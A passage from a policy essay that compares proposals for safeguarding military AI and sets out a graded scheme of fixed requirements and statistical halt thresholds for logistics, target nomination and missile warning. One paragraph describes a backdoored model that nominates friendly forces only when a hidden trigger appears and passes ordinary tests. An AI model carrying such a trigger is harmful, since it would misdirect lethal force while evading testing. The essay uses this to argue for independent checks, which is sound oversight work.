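The argument applies only to layers that fail for different reasons, so a military rule should specify what makes each layer independent, such as a different sensor or a reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer.

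### Four proposals for military AI

Several researchers have proposed safeguards that combine fixed requirements with measured risk. Boulanin's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025) presents a structured risk assessment that also covers decision support for targeting. The Federation of American Scientists memo covers nuclear forces, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cover decision support in general, and CSET covers the commanders who use it.

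| Proposal | Fixed requirements | Measurements | Result that stops use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Stricter oversight where failure could affect escalation or deterrence | Hallucination, over-reliance by operators, resistance to attack | None |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Review of each target, a named accountable person, legal review, readable logs | Reliability, security, faithfulness to the operator's intent | None |
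| CSET | Set times and places for use, qualified operators, an AI officer in each unit | Performance data shared as part of regular certification | None |
| Boulanin | Limits on targets, area and duration, legal review, trained operators | Tests for a defined use, repeated after each significant update | Effects that nobody can anticipate and control |

The Federation of American Scientists memo has the most detailed plan for who would do the work. Five defence and nuclear offices would write the framework, and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it with Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the nuclear arsenal. Strategic Command knows best how operators work, but it would be judging systems it wants to use.

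Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo gives the strongest reason not to rely on measured rates alone. Someone could tamper with a model so that it nominates friendly forces only when a particular trigger appears. It would pass any number of ordinary tests, and research suggests that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. A second source independent of the model could still catch the false target. The memo also calls for suppliers to declare any limits on how well people can interpret their models, which would help a command decide where it needs that second source.

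CSET wants commanders to decide in advance when and where their staff may use the software, and operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination. This leaves decisions to people close to where the software is used. But CSET also wants forces to be ready to adjust the software's settings as their tolerance for risk changes, and under pressure they could end up accepting weaker evidence. Commanders should be free to tighten limits set outside their command but not to loosen them.

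Boulanin considers three responses to the risk of generative AI in weapons: accept it, avoid it by pausing or abandoning the technology, or reduce it. He rejects acceptance because the technology is too unreliable. He thinks avoidance would be reasonable until there are better ways to evaluate reliability, but that the major powers would not agree to a pause or trust each other to keep one, so he concentrates on reducing the risk. His objection to avoidance is convincing for a worldwide pause but not for a single task, because a command can refuse to use a language model for missile warning without agreement from China or Russia, and still use one for supply reports.

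He also expected strict testing and certification to slow adoption, though he warned that some states would field immature systems anyway. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has since listed test and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

### One scheme for three uses

Except for Boulanin's general condition, the proposals do not specify a result that would make a command stop using a system. A graded scheme can supply one. It sets minimum safeguards according to the worst outcome an error could plausibly cause if every safeguard failed, then uses measurements to determine whether use may continue. The figures in this example are illustrative.

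| | Logistics summary | Target nomination | Missile-warning assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | A unit runs short of fuel for a day | Civilians die in a wrongful strike | A leader launches nuclear weapons on a false warning |
| Fixed requirements | AI label, a link from each figure to its source, an officer confirms quantities before a delivery | A judgment from the original image before seeing the AI's, a second independent source, a limit on the age of records, a named approving officer | AI never counts as confirmation of an attack, raw sensor data stay visible, two reviewers work separately, the centre can work without AI |
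| What the command measures | Share of figures that differ from the source | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, true targets they reject, wrongful strikes | False alarms and missed attacks in simulations, errors that pass each safeguard |
| Who accepts the risk | Head of supply | Senior official outside the command that wants the strikes | Defence secretary, within limits set by Congress |
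| Result that halts use | 8 wrong figures in a monthly sample of 300 | Fewer than 188 of 200 planted errors caught, or any strike on a false nomination | Any false threat that passes the automatic cross-check |

For the logistics summary, the command can assume that the software works until there is good evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the limit is one wrong figure in 100, and each month a clerk checks 300 figures against the original reports. If eight or more are wrong, the command halts the tool and the staff goes back to reading the reports. A tool exactly at the limit would average about three wrong figures a month and would reach eight only about 1 percent of the time, so unnecessary halts would be rare. A tool that got 5 percent wrong would reach eight in about 98 percent of months. If a mistake about ammunition could leave a unit defenceless, that part of the summary belongs in a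 higher grade.

For target nomination, the command should assume that the safeguards do not work until drills show that they do. If the requirement is to catch 90 percent of false nominations, catching 180 out of 200 planted errors is not enough, because reviewers with a somewhat lower true rate could do that by luck. Catching 188 would show, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 90 percent. The command needs separate results for each type of error: invented facts, wrong labels and outdated records. It should also halt use if reviewers reject more than 5 percent of true targets.

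A strike on a false nomination should halt nominations of that type until investigators know why the false one passed, even if the drill results are good. One strike is little evidence of the overall error rate, but it may reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant in the drills. The limit on the age of records is meant to prevent errors such as the one in Minab.

For missile warning, no feasible test could show that the risk is low enough, so test results can justify tighter restrictions on the AI but should never justify a larger role. The AI may draw an operator's attention to something, but the existing procedure must still confirm an attack from other sensors. In the event tree for the warning centre, one false threat passes the automatic cross-check every ten years on average. If that estimate is right, halting use each time would cause little disruption, and the chance of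 two in one year is only about one in 200. Two in one year would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate is wrong.

One of the fixed requirements is that the centre can still work if it stops using the AI, so operators need regular practice without it. Exercises should include scenarios with real attacks as well as false ones, to show whether stricter checks have made the staff too slow to believe a true warning.

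### What the scheme costs

The drills for target nomination take up a lot of staff time. They use 200 planted errors of each of three types, or 600 in all, so if one case in five contains an error, reviewers have to work through 3,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or just over three full days for a cell of 20 people. If the supplier delivers a new version every month, the cell will spend about a tenth of its time on drills. Some good teams will also fail. A team with a true detection rate of 95 percent has about a one in five chance of falling below the required 188, and the command then has to test it again or do without the software in the meantime.

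The fixed requirements also slow down every nomination. If forming a separate judgment and finding a second source raises the review time from 10 minutes to 20, the same cell can approve at most 480 targets a day instead of 960. Some real targets will move before the review ends, and soldiers may be under fire while they wait. An emergency exception is reasonable, but it should let the staff set aside the AI's nomination and act on other evidence under the ordinary rules. Letting them act on the nomination without the review would remove the safeguard when they have the least time to notice a mistake.

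A low risk score can also become a reason to drop a safeguard. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 nominations are false and reviewers catch 90 percent of them, so two get through. A new version of the software makes only two false nominations per 1,000. An official who wants to save staff could point out that two would still get through without any reviewers. But if the reviewers are removed and the enemy adopts better decoys that raise false nominations to 50 per 1,000, all 50 will reach the commander instead of about five. Without reviewers, the command may not find out that the error rate has changed until it examines the targets it has struck.

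The minimum safeguards should therefore depend on how bad a failure could be, not on the latest score. But if drills show that a third signature catches nothing the first two people missed, it wastes time and may make those two less careful. The command could then replace it with a check that uses a different source, provided that someone outside the command agrees and the new check first performs at least as well in drills.
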